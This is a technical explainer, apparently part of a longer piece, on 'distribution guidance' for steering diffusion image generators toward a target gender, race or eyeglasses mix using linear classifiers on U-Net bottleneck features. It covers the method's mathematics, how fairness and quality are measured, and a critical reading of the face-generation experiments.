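# Steering batches of generated images toward a target demographic mix with classifiers on diffusion U-Net bottleneck features

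## How a diffusion model makes images and how its demographic mix is measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by removing noise, step by step, from a random starting pattern. Most widely used text-to-image systems are diffusion models or close relatives. They learn from large collections of existing pictures and pick up how often those pictures show women or men, young or old people, and light or dark skin. A request for "a photo of a doctor" may therefore return mostly men. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy called distribution guidance, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The operator sets a target distribution, meaning the proportions wanted among the generated images, such as half women and half men. A small classifier on the model's internal features, called the attribute distribution predictor, supplies a signal that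 pushes a whole batch of images toward that target while they are still forming.

There is little doubt that these skews exist. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) says that diffusion models inherit the imbalances of their training data and often exaggerate them, citing three 2023 studies by Perera and Patel, Bianchi and colleagues, and Luccioni and colleagues. According to Parihar and colleagues, Perera and Patel found that face generators that take no text produced more light-skinned than dark-skinned faces even after training on balanced data. If so, the generator adds a skew of its own, and better data collection would not be enough to remove it. The studies are three years old and concern older models, so they are a poor guide to the size of the skew in any current system.

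### From noise to image

Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, where $T$ is often 1,000. As $t$ increases, the number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image goes from almost intact to almost pure noise. The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, give its training loss as the mean squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added.

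A prediction of the noise is also, implicitly, a prediction of the picture. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, rearranged the mixing formula to get

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

This is the one-step clean estimate, the denoiser's prediction, made in a single pass, of the finished image from a noisy one. Early in the process the estimate is blurry, because many finished images are compatible with the same heavily noised $x_t$ and predicting their average minimizes the squared error. d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that the coarse content of an image, including gender, also takes shape in this phase.

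To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise and moves from each timestep to the one before it. In the method of Song and colleagues, known as DDIM, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \hat{x}_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}} + \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Each step moves to the estimate of the clean image, then adds back slightly less noise than there was before. The method can also skip timesteps, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the sampler that preceded it. In its usual form it adds no new randomness along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the final image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) notes. Researchers studying bias can therefore run the same starting noise with and without an intervention and attribute any difference between the two faces to the intervention. The steps can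 also run in reverse with little error, which turns a real photograph into the series of noisy images that would have led to it.

### The U-Net and the route of the prompt

The denoiser in these models is a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, passes the noisy image through layers that reduce its width and height and increase the number of channels, the separate values held at each position. Its second half, the decoder, expands the result back to full size. The narrowest point, between the encoder and decoder, is the bottleneck. Skip connections carry features from each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. In one common design for images of 256 by 256 pixels, the bottleneck is a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 512 channels. That is 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the image.

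Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image model, runs diffusion on compressed images. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to compress images into a smaller grid and restore them, then ran the whole diffusion process on the small grids. In an example from *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025), a 64 by 64 grid with four channels represents a 256 by 256 pixel colour image using one-twelfth as many numbers. The U-Net and its bottleneck work as before, but on the compressed grid.

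The prompt takes its own path into the network. A frozen language model, such as CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) or T5, turns the words into a list of vectors, the prompt's embedding. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then bring the embedding together with the image features:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position in the image supplies a query vector (a row of $Q$), and each prompt vector supplies a key (in $K$) and a value (in $V$), all of length $d$. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each query matches each key, the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. For example, the word "doctor" can strongly influence a patch that is turning into a face.

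A method can therefore correct a skew in two places. Text-side methods work on the prompt, its embedding or the layers that take it as input. Distribution guidance works on features in the middle of the denoiser, which models without text input also have. In a text-to-image model, the two places are not independent, because cross-attention mixes the prompt into the features before they reach the bottleneck.

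### Steering with a classifier

Distribution guidance grew out of an earlier technique, classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol used to make a diffusion model produce images of a chosen class. The reasoning rests on Bayes' rule. The probability of a noisy image given class $y$ is proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)$, so the gradient of its logarithm is the sum of two gradients. The denoiser already supplies the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, which equals $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. A classifier $p_\phi$ supplies the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x_t)$. Adding the two and converting the sum back into a noise prediction gives

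$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$$

The last factor is the change to the pixels that most quickly raises the classifier's probability for $y$. At every timestep, the sampler takes an ordinary DDIM step with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$.

Bayes' rule corresponds to a strength $s$ of 1, which was too weak in tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. At that strength, images from a model without class input reached about 50 percent classifier confidence and did not look like the intended class. At a strength of 10 they did, but they were less varied. Recall, the share of real images that fall inside the region the generated ones cover, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44. This trade-off between matching the target and keeping variety applies to any method that pushes images toward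 an attribute with a classifier's gradient.

An ordinary image classifier cannot guide sampling directly because it was trained on clean photographs, and images early in sampling are almost pure noise. A gradient that raises its score on such images may not bring out the attribute. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on noised images and also gave it the timestep. This approach requires training a new classifier from scratch on noisy data for each attribute, and running a compute-intensive backward pass through it at each sampling step. One could instead apply an off-the-shelf classifier to the one-step clean estimate, but that estimate is blurry early in sampling, when the coarse content is forming.

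Text-to-image systems routinely use another kind of guidance to make images fit their prompts. Instead of using a classifier, it combines two predictions from the model, one made with the prompt and one made without it (*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, 2022). This does not reduce demographic skew and may increase it. d'Audiffret and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which the imbalance grew with the strength of the guidance.

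### What the bottleneck features encode

Research on photo editing led to a way around the noisy-image problem. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, wanted to change one attribute of an image, such as a smile, without altering the generator. Shifting the predicted noise did almost nothing, because the DDIM step uses that noise twice, subtracting it to form the clean estimate and then adding it back, so the two changes nearly cancel. They therefore applied the shift only when computing the clean estimate. The edits then worked, but a shift fitted to one face distorted other faces.

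Kwon and colleagues found that the shift worked better at the bottleneck, whose features they named h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines h-space more strictly as the bottleneck activations at all timesteps. Kwon and colleagues trained a very small network to produce a shift that changed the picture in the same direction, in CLIP's embedding space, as the change from "face" to "smiling face". Training used a thousand images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, with the generator frozen.

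The resulting shifts carried over between images, so one that added a smile to one face added a smile to others. Doubling the shift strengthened the smile, and reversing its sign had the opposite effect, even though training had never included reversed shifts. Shifts for different attributes could be added together. The average of the shifts for 20 images worked about as well as a shift computed for each image, and reusing a single shift at every timestep gave nearly the same result. The shifts could also change age and gender, and the approach worked on images of dogs, churches and bedrooms and on painted portraits.

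Kwon and colleagues also repeated the training at layers other than the bottleneck, which is the eighth layer. Training at the first six layers produced hardly any visible change, and training beyond the ninth produced severe artefacts. The seventh and ninth layers could be made to work with careful tuning. Kwon and colleagues say the bottleneck works best because it holds the most compressed information and no skip connection feeds directly into it.

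The evidence for consistency is mostly pictures selected as examples. The user study measured the quality of the edits instead. For ordinary facial attributes, 80 participants preferred them about 95 percent of the time to edits from a rival method that retrains the whole generator. Kwon and colleagues reported that the regularity seemed to weaken toward the end of the process. They also found that the space did not divide neatly by class on ImageNet, so a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange each needed a different direction. They did not test models that work on compressed grids, such as Stable Diffusion, and warned that the features might mean something different in those models.

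They also only modified the bottleneck features, and mentioned in passing that information could be read from them. But if a fixed shift in these features turns unsmiling faces into smiling ones, some boundary in the feature space should separate the two kinds of face, and a simple classifier may be able to tell them apart there even when the image is still mostly noise. Distribution guidance depends on a classifier being able to do this.

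### Measuring the mix and the quality

The usual measure of demographic mix is the fairness discrepancy (FD). Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, defined it as the distance between the average output of an attribute classifier on a reference distribution and its average output on the generated images. Parihar and colleagues replaced the reference with a vector of equal proportions, $\bar{p}$:

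$$\text{FD} = \left\lVert \bar{p} - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\,y(x)\,] \right\rVert_2$$

Here $y(x)$ is the list of probabilities that a separate classifier assigns to image $x$, one for each value of the attribute, and the expectation is the average over the generated images. Suppose that the average comes to 75 percent men and 25 percent women against a target of 50/50. Each proportion is off by 0.25, and

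$$\text{FD} = \sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.354$$

With two values and an even target, FD ranges from 0 to about 0.707, the score of a generator that produces only men. With four values and an even target, the worst score is about 0.866, so FDs for gender and for a four-way race label are on slightly different scales. FD also depends on the number of images. A perfectly fair generator sampled only 100 times would have an average FD of about 0.056 by chance.

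FD is also reliable only if its classifier is accurate, and Choi and colleagues required high accuracy. If a classifier labels one woman in ten as a man and makes no mistakes with men, it measures a balanced set as 45 percent women and 55 percent men, which gives an FD of about 0.07. Averaging probabilities causes another problem, because a hundred ambiguous faces, each scored at 50 percent, would have an FD of zero, the same as fifty women and fifty men.

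A generator could balance its output and ruin the pictures, so papers report a quality score beside FD, normally the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge*. It passes the generated images and a set of reference images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and compares the two clouds of features by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

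$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for "generated" and "reference", and a lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as images get noisier, blurrier or more swirled, or as more pictures of unrelated objects are mixed into a set of faces.

FID reflects the demographic mix of the images as well as their quality. Parihar and colleagues computed it against a reference set balanced for the attribute in question. A generator that produces 80 percent women will differ from such a set in its average features even if every face is flawless, so correcting the proportions can lower the FID without improving any picture. FID values are also hard to compare between papers, because the choice of reference images and small differences in code both shift the result.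 For this reason, Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed their competitors' scores wherever they could.

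## Distribution guidance: how a linear classifier steers a whole batch

Distribution guidance starts with training the attribute distribution predictor, a set of linear classifiers that estimate an attribute such as gender from the bottleneck features. The operator does this once for each attribute. Then, whenever the generator samples a batch of images, the method computes a loss from the classifiers' outputs and uses its gradient to shift each image's features so that the whole batch comes closer to the target distribution.

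### Training the predictor

The training faces come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs. To label them for gender and race, Parihar and colleagues used CLIP to score each photograph's similarity to a phrase, "a male" or "a black person". They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring images as positive examples and the 1,000 lowest-scoring as negative ones. CLIP was inaccurate for eyeglasses, so they used the dataset's own labels for that attribute.

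This selection leaves out the faces in the middle of CLIP's ranking. The gender predictor learns from 1,000 faces that strongly resemble "a male" and 1,000 that hardly do, so it has to interpolate the boundary between them. As the derivation below shows, guidance acts most strongly on images near that boundary, the kind missing from the training set.

Each photograph then needs bottleneck features at every noise level. Parihar and colleagues ran DDIM in reverse over 49 timesteps, which gradually turned the photograph into noise, and stored the features at each one. All 49 sets of features take the photograph's label, so 2,000 photographs give 98,000 labelled examples, 2,000 for each timestep. A separate linear layer for each timestep learns to predict the label. It has two outputs, one per attribute value, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. With only two values, this amounts to

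$$p_i = \sigma(w_t^{\top} h_i + b_t)$$

where $h_i$ holds the bottleneck features of image $i$, $w_t$ is the difference between the weight vectors of the two outputs, $b_t$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For gender, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that image $i$ shows a man.

The face model in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* has 32,768 bottleneck features. With that many features, two outputs at each of 49 timesteps require about 3.2 million weights, which matches the count Parihar and colleagues report. They trained for five passes over the data in batches of 64, which took 484 seconds on one graphics card. They also tried two larger designs, a small convolutional network (CNN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which stacks several layers with nonlinear functions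 between them.

| Classifier | Average test accuracy | Parameters | Guidance time relative to linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.1% | 3.2 million | 1.0 |
| CNN | 90.8% | 74 million | 2.5 |
| MLP | 95.2% | 200 million | 2.0 |

They chose the linear version for its size and speed, although the MLP made about 40 percent fewer errors. The CNN has 23 times as many parameters as the linear layer and still did slightly worse, so the attribute must be close to linearly separable in these features. The table gives accuracy on test images, which is more informative than training accuracy because a layer with some 65,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 examples. If the test images, like the training images, came from the two ends of CLIP's ranking, accuracy on ordinary faces would be lower.

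A predictor that mislabels one group more often than the other would skew the batch. If it labels one woman in ten as a man but no man as a woman, its estimate reaches 50/50 when the batch is about 56 percent women, and the guidance stops there. Parihar and colleagues list this dependence on accurate labels among the method's limitations.

The predictor needs few training images. Parihar and colleagues trained gender classifiers on sets of 100 to 10,000 images and compared the linear layer with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, applied to the one-step clean estimate. With 500 images, the linear layer exceeded 90 percent accuracy at most timesteps, while ResNet-50 needed far more images to perform similarly. (The caption of their graph gives the number as 200, which the graph does not include.) *Discovering Interpretable Directions* reports a similar result for photo editing. A handful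 of labelled examples was enough to find a direction for "smile" in h-space, while finding one in the starting noise took more than 200.

The classifier is highly accurate even at noisy timesteps, where the picture is hardly visible, because DDIM adds no randomness and the noisy image already determines the finished face. Guidance is a harder test, since the classifier learns from inverted photographs but must then work on images that the model is generating, including ones that earlier guidance steps have altered. It does not transfer to every model, and Stable Diffusion needed a classifier trained on its own images.

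Fitting the layers takes only part of the preparation time. *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports that preparing distribution guidance on Stable Diffusion takes 2.93 hours per attribute. The difference between that and 484 seconds is probably the time spent producing and inverting the training images. An operator who wants to balance gender, age and race has to do this preparation three times. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* proposes a way to avoid it. The method also works in h-space, but it tags each image and steers it toward the chosen distribution without an auxiliary classifier.

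### One step of sampling

The sampler starts with a batch of $N$ noise patterns, usually 100, and denoises them together. At each timestep it does the following:

1. Run the encoder on all $N$ noisy images to get their bottleneck features $h_1,\dots,h_N$.
2. Apply the linear layer for this timestep to each image to get its probabilities.
3. Add up the probabilities for each attribute value and divide by $N$. The result is the estimated mix of the batch.
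4. Compute the chi-square distance $L$ between this estimate and the target distribution.
5. Move each image's features a short way down the gradient of that distance: $\tilde h_i = h_i - \gamma\,\nabla_{h_i} L$.
6. Run the decoder on the edited features $\tilde h_i$ to get a new noise prediction.
7. Take a DDIM step with that prediction.

The strength $\gamma$ was 1,500 in the main experiments. Raising it brought the mix closer to the target but worsened the FID, so Parihar and colleagues chose 1,500 as a compromise.

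Step 5 takes little compute because the gradient passes through only one linear layer. Another technique, universal guidance, applies an ordinary image classifier to the one-step clean estimate, so the gradient must pass back through that whole classifier. Parihar and colleagues found universal guidance seven times slower.

Editing only the bottleneck also limits unwanted changes to the rest of the image, because the skip connections still carry unedited detail from the encoder to the decoder. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* swapped the bottleneck features of two images at every timestep without changing their noise. This exchanged high-level content such as gender, but not the backgrounds.

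Step 3 recomputes the estimate at every timestep, so the guidance corrects itself. If the batch drifts toward women, the push toward men grows. If the estimate matches the target, the gradient is zero and denoising continues as usual.

### Whether the edit survives the DDIM step

Step 7 raises the cancellation problem that Kwon and colleagues met when they shifted the predicted noise. If the edit changes the noise prediction by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both places where the DDIM formula uses it, the next noisy image changes by

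$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

The term before the minus sign comes from the noise that the sampler adds back, and the term after it comes from the clean estimate. If $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step, which is plausible when 49 steps cover the whole process, the two terms are 0.671 and 0.742. The net effect is $-0.071\,\Delta\epsilon$, about a tenth of what the clean estimate alone would contribute. In a run of 1,000 small steps, the net effect of each step might be less than one percent of the clean estimate's contribution.

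Parihar and colleagues say only that they update the batch with DDIM using the new noise prediction, which on a plain reading puts the edit into both terms of the DDIM update. They do not mention Kwon and colleagues' remedy, an asymmetric step that uses the edited noise only in the clean estimate.

The method may still work because the surviving part has the same sign at every step, so a push that keeps its direction accumulates over the run. Classifier guidance works with DDIM even though Dhariwal and Nichol also put its altered noise into both terms. The most direct evidence comes from *Discovering Interpretable Directions*, which applied bottleneck edits to both terms and still changed age, gender and expression. The asymmetric step only amplified those edits, and it required running the denoiser twice per step.

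The choice still matters to anyone who rebuilds the method, because a strength tuned for one kind of step would be wrong for the other. *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion* reports timings that give a weak clue about which kind of step one other group used. In its tests, an image took 2.85 seconds with distribution guidance and 1.78 seconds without it. Computing the gradient of a linear layer should not add 60 percent to the time. A second decoder pass might explain part of the difference, but so might an inefficient implementation.

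### Which images move

Parihar and colleagues say that distribution guidance changes the images that are easiest to change, those close to the boundary between the two attribute values. They do not derive this, but it follows from their update formula. Let $r$ be the target share of men and $q$ the average of the $p_i$ over the batch. In one standard form, the chi-square distance is

$$L = \frac{(q-r)^2}{r} + \frac{(q-r)^2}{1-r} = \frac{(q-r)^2}{r(1-r)}$$

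The features of image $i$ affect $L$ only through $p_i$, and the slope of the logistic function is $p_i(1-p_i)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_{h_i} L = \frac{2(q-r)}{N\,r(1-r)}\;\cdot\; p_i(1-p_i)\;\cdot\; w_t$$

The fraction on the left depends on how far the batch is from its target. Both it and the vector $w_t$ are the same for every image, so every image moves in the same direction. Only the middle factor, $p_i(1-p_i)$, differs between images. It peaks at 0.25 when $p_i$ is 0.5 and falls toward zero as the classifier becomes confident either way.

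For example, a batch of four images might have predicted probabilities of being male of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.90. Their average is 0.40 and the target is 0.50, so distribution guidance pushes toward "male". The last column of the table shows what sample guidance would do if its goal for each image were "male". It follows the gradient of $\log p_i$, which gives the factor $1-p_i$.

| Predicted probability of "male" | Distribution guidance, $p(1-p)$ | Sample guidance toward "male", $1-p$ |
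|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Distribution guidance moves the borderline image, at 0.45, five times as far as the image at 0.05, whereas sample guidance pushes hardest on the face that looks least like a man. The difference is larger in the predicted probabilities. A given shift along $w_t$ changes $p_i$ most when $p_i$ is near 0.5. Because the size of the step and the sensitivity of $p_i$ to it are both proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, a small step changes the probability in proportion to the square of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The image at 0.45 accounts for 63 percent of the rise in the batch average, and the image at 0.05 for about 2 percent. The image at 0.90, which the classifier already labels male, moves further toward "male" too, nearly twice as far as the one at 0.05.

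The pattern holds for any loss computed from the batch average alone, not only chi-square. Such a loss changes the shared fraction but leaves the ratios between images unchanged.

This also gives a reason to expect better pictures, because large shifts in the features are the most likely to produce artefacts. The gradient is the direction in which a small total movement of the features reduces the loss most. Distribution guidance therefore corrects the average with little movement, and most of that movement is in faces that need only a small change.

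The strength is as high as 1,500 because the formula produces small gradients. In a batch of 100 with 30 percent men and an even target, the shared fraction is 0.016. A borderline image therefore has a gradient of 0.004 times $w_t$, which the strength turns into a shift of six times $w_t$. Because the gradient contains $1/N$, the same strength would shift each image ten times as far in a batch of ten. A skewed target also increases the gradient, which for a given error is about 2.8 times as large with a target of 10 percent as with an even target.

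With three or more attribute values, the guidance direction varies between images. Each image's gradient mixes the values' weight vectors in proportions that depend on its own probabilities, so an image whose probability is split mainly between two values moves mostly along the line between their weight vectors. To balance two attributes at once, Parihar and colleagues add the guidance from two predictors. Balancing each attribute does not guarantee equal shares of every combination, since a batch split equally between black women and white men would meet 50/50 targets for both gender and race. Parihar and colleagues therefore also ran tests with targets for the combinations, such as a quarter each of black men, black women, white men and white women.

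### The direction of the push

Since $w_t$ is the same for every image, distribution guidance on a binary attribute amounts to an h-space edit of the kind Kwon and colleagues studied, with the strength set automatically for each image. A shared direction can work because, as they found, one shift has the same effect on different faces.

A shared direction can also change attributes it was not meant to change. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* built edit directions by averaging the difference between images with an attribute and images without it, and used CLIP to measure what else changed. The direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32, but it changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. These attributes occur together in the training photographs, and the direction captured all of them.

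The remedy there was to subtract the overlap with the unwanted directions:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

After this projection, the direction for glasses changed age by 0.13 and gender by 0.07, though its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Distribution guidance's update rule has no such correction. The figures do not carry over exactly, because a trained classifier's weights are not a difference of averages. But guidance could still change other attributes unintentionally, because a classifier trained on celebrity photographs can use anything that correlates with the label. For example, a classifier that partly relies on age to recognise men could make a batch older while balancing its gender.

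### Why not assign each image a value in advance

Sample guidance is the simpler alternative. For a batch of 100 with an even target, the operator picks 50 images at random and guides them toward "male" and the other 50 toward "female". Parihar and colleagues argue that this is too strict. They say classifiers work badly on very noisy images, so guidance is effective only in the later stages of denoising. By then some faces already have clear features, and forcing them to switch gender distorts them.

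That argument applies better to classifiers that work on noisy pixels than to the paper's own predictor, which is accurate at most timesteps. Yet sample guidance with the same predictor still did worse than distribution guidance in the paper's tests on faces. A likelier cause is that sample guidance assigns each image's target at random. With an even split, each image has a 50 percent chance of a target that contradicts the face it would otherwise show. In a batch of 100, 50 images on average would have to switch, whether the batch would otherwise have contained 30 men or 50. Distribution guidance needs about 20 switches in the first case and none in the second.

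The four images in the table are a small example of this. If 0.5 is the dividing line, one image shows a man, and changing only the image at 0.45 would balance the batch. Randomly assigning two images to be men and two to be women requires either one change or three, with equal probability. Only one of the six possible assignments changes the image at 0.45 and no other.

One clear advantage of sample guidance is that its push does not fade for images far from the goal. If every image in a batch has a 0.01 probability of being male, sample guidance toward "male" applies a factor of 0.99 to each, while distribution guidance applies a factor of 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the factor for a borderline image. Distribution guidance is therefore weakest, relative to the size of the problem, when the generator is most one-sided. Raising the strength helps, but it also increases the push on any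 borderline images in the batch.

The related method in *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, which also mainly shifts images near a boundary, ran into this limit. In one test, the prompt "a photo of food on a table" mostly produced vegetables. Guidance raised the number of burgers in the displayed set from one to five, but could not produce an even split without harming the images.

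### What the average leaves out

The loss depends only on the average probability, so it has the same flaw as FD. It falls to zero for a hundred faces that the classifier scores at 0.5 each, just as it does for fifty clear men and fifty clear women, and the guidance then stops. Parihar and colleagues compute FD with a separately trained classifier, which guards against errors peculiar to the predictor but doesn't help here, because a face that really is ambiguous should score near 0.5 with both the classifier and the predictor.

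The update rule can make every image ambiguous. If four images all start at 0.20, each has the same factor of 0.16, so they rise together until they reach 0.5, and nothing in the loss pushes any of them back. Images in a real batch start at more varied values, and those closer to the boundary move faster, which separates them from the others. The denoiser probably also helps prevent ambiguity, because it learned from photographs in which most faces are easy to classify. The examples that Parihar and colleagues print show recognisable men and women, so a complete collapse into ambiguity seems unlikely in practice. A partial collapse could still lower the FD without adding any clearly male faces. Assigning each image to its more probable value and counting the results would reveal it.

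The method works less well on small batches. A batch of one can meet a 50/50 target only with an ambiguous face. In Parihar and colleagues' test of batch size, the FD for gender was 0.108 with batches of two and 0.046 with batches of 100. A user who requests one to four pictures would therefore benefit little unless the operator pooled requests into larger batches.

Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, raise a more basic objection. They point out that distribution guidance minimises a distance to the target but that its construction does not ensure the samples follow the target exactly. Their alternative starts from a rule that Jeffrey proposed in 1957 for revising probabilities. If $p(y)$ is the share of attribute value $y$ in the generator's usual output and $p^*(y)$ is the share wanted, the new distribution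 of images is

$$p^*(x) = p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The rule makes images more probable if they are likely to belong to an under-represented group and less probable if they are likely to belong to an over-represented one. It guides each image separately, using the gradient of the logarithm of the sum, so it also works on a batch of one. It requires the operator to measure the generator's usual mix beforehand, whereas distribution guidance estimates the mix during generation.

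In the four-image example, with 40 percent men as the usual share, the rule gives slopes of 0.023, 0.073, 0.101 and 0.031 with respect to the classifier's score. The images rank in the same order as under distribution guidance, and the one at 0.45 again has the largest slope. Borderline images therefore get larger slopes because of the shape of the logistic function, whether or not the batch is guided as a whole.

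Jeffrey's rule also requires the distribution of images within each group to stay the same. There should be more men, but they should vary in the same way as the men the generator already produced. Razafindralambo and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler only approximates this, because the formula is exact for finished images but not for noisy ones. Distribution guidance is not designed to preserve this distribution, even in theory. The men it adds come mostly from faces that were close to the classifier's boundary, so the men as a group may look more androgynous than before. FD would not reflect this difference, because it measures only the balance between groups.

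## Faces from a model that takes no text

Parihar and colleagues ran their main tests on P2, a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ celebrity photographs. It generates faces without a prompt, so text-side methods cannot be used. Without guidance, it produces mostly women, mostly white faces and mostly faces without glasses. They generated 10,000 images for each method and attribute, and computed FID against 5,000 photographs chosen to match the target. The setting probably favours distribution guidance, because its predictor learns from the same photographs as the generator, and those photographs should be easy to invert.

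### Balancing one attribute

The target was an even split in every case. Race had only two values, white and Black, and brown-skinned faces counted as Black.

| Method | Gender FD | Race FD | Eyeglasses FD | Gender FID | Race FID | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.178 | 0.334 | 0.251 | 54.59 | 60.01 | 75.21 |
| Universal guidance, 2,000 training images | 0.193 | 0.377 | 0.189 | 52.10 | 93.42 | 64.55 |
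| Universal guidance, 30,000 training images | 0.127 | 0.326 | 0.051 | 48.94 | 58.52 | 78.57 |
| Latent editing | 0.001 | 0.214 | 0.330 | 37.40 | 42.69 | 75.04 |
| Sample guidance | 0.113 | 0.184 | 0.118 | 51.46 | 56.53 | 57.63 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.049 | 0.113 | 0.014 | 50.27 | 52.38 | 51.78 |

These FDs are probably not the Euclidean distance that the paper defines. They fit a simpler measure, the gap between the target share and the actual share. If 32.2 percent of the unguided faces are men, the gap is 0.178 from a target of 50 percent men and 0.478 from a target of 80 percent, which matches the unguided FDs in this test and another on the same generator. Under the Euclidean definition, an FD of 0.178 would mean about 37 percent men, and the FD in the other test would then be 0.60. The race figures in the same two tests, 0.334 and 0.734, also fit the simpler measure if 16.6 percent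 of the faces are Black. A later re-run by d'Audiffret and colleagues gave an unguided gender FD of 0.257. This is close to 0.178 times √2, as expected if they used the Euclidean distance and the original test did not.

On this reading, and assuming the results fell short of the target rather than overshooting it, distribution guidance raised the share of men from 32 to 45 percent, of faces with glasses from 25 to 49 percent, and of Black faces from 17 to 39 percent, which left race clearly unbalanced.

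Universal guidance, which applies an ordinary image classifier to the model's one-step estimate of the clean image, did much worse. With a classifier trained on 2,000 images, the same number used for the bottleneck predictor, it made the mix of gender and race slightly more skewed than no guidance did. Training the classifier on all 30,000 photographs helped with glasses, but it raised the FID above that of the unguided model and hardly changed the race mix.

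Universal guidance was also seven times slower than guidance at the bottleneck, and working with images may not be the only reason. In its original form, it repeats its correction several times within each denoising step. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) describes a method that steers with CLIP without these repeats and samples about five times faster. If Parihar and colleagues kept the repeats, these could account for much of the sevenfold difference.

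Sample guidance is intermediate between universal and distribution guidance, because it uses the bottleneck predictor but fixes a value for each image in advance. Switching from universal guidance with 2,000 images to sample guidance lowered the FD for race by 0.193, and switching from sample to distribution guidance lowered it by another 0.071. For glasses, the second switch produced the larger reduction (0.104 against 0.071), and for gender the two reductions were about equal. So both the bottleneck features and the batch-wide loss seem to contribute, although universal guidance differs from the other methods in more than the location of its classifier.

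For gender, the FIDs of sample guidance and distribution guidance differ by only 1.2 points. This gap means little, since distribution guidance with the same batch size scored 51.64 in another of the paper's tests, 1.4 points worse than in this one. The gaps for race and glasses, about four and six points, are harder to attribute to chance.

Another experiment traces the distortion to faces far from the gender classifier's boundary. Parihar and colleagues sorted generated faces of women into four groups by their distance from this boundary, then guided each group toward "male". The two nearest groups changed easily. The two farthest came out distorted, and their FID against real photographs of men was worse. Under distribution guidance, most of the faces that changed gender came from the two nearest groups, while under sample guidance they came about equally from all four. The distribution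 guidance result agrees with the update formula, in which the push is largest near the boundary.

They also tried MaGNET, which samples evenly from everything a generator can produce and uses no information about attributes. It ran on StyleGAN2, an older type of generator trained on other photographs, so its FIDs are not comparable. Sampling more evenly did little by itself to balance the attributes. Gender FD fell only from 0.307 to 0.267, and the scores for race and glasses barely changed.

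### A rival with better scores

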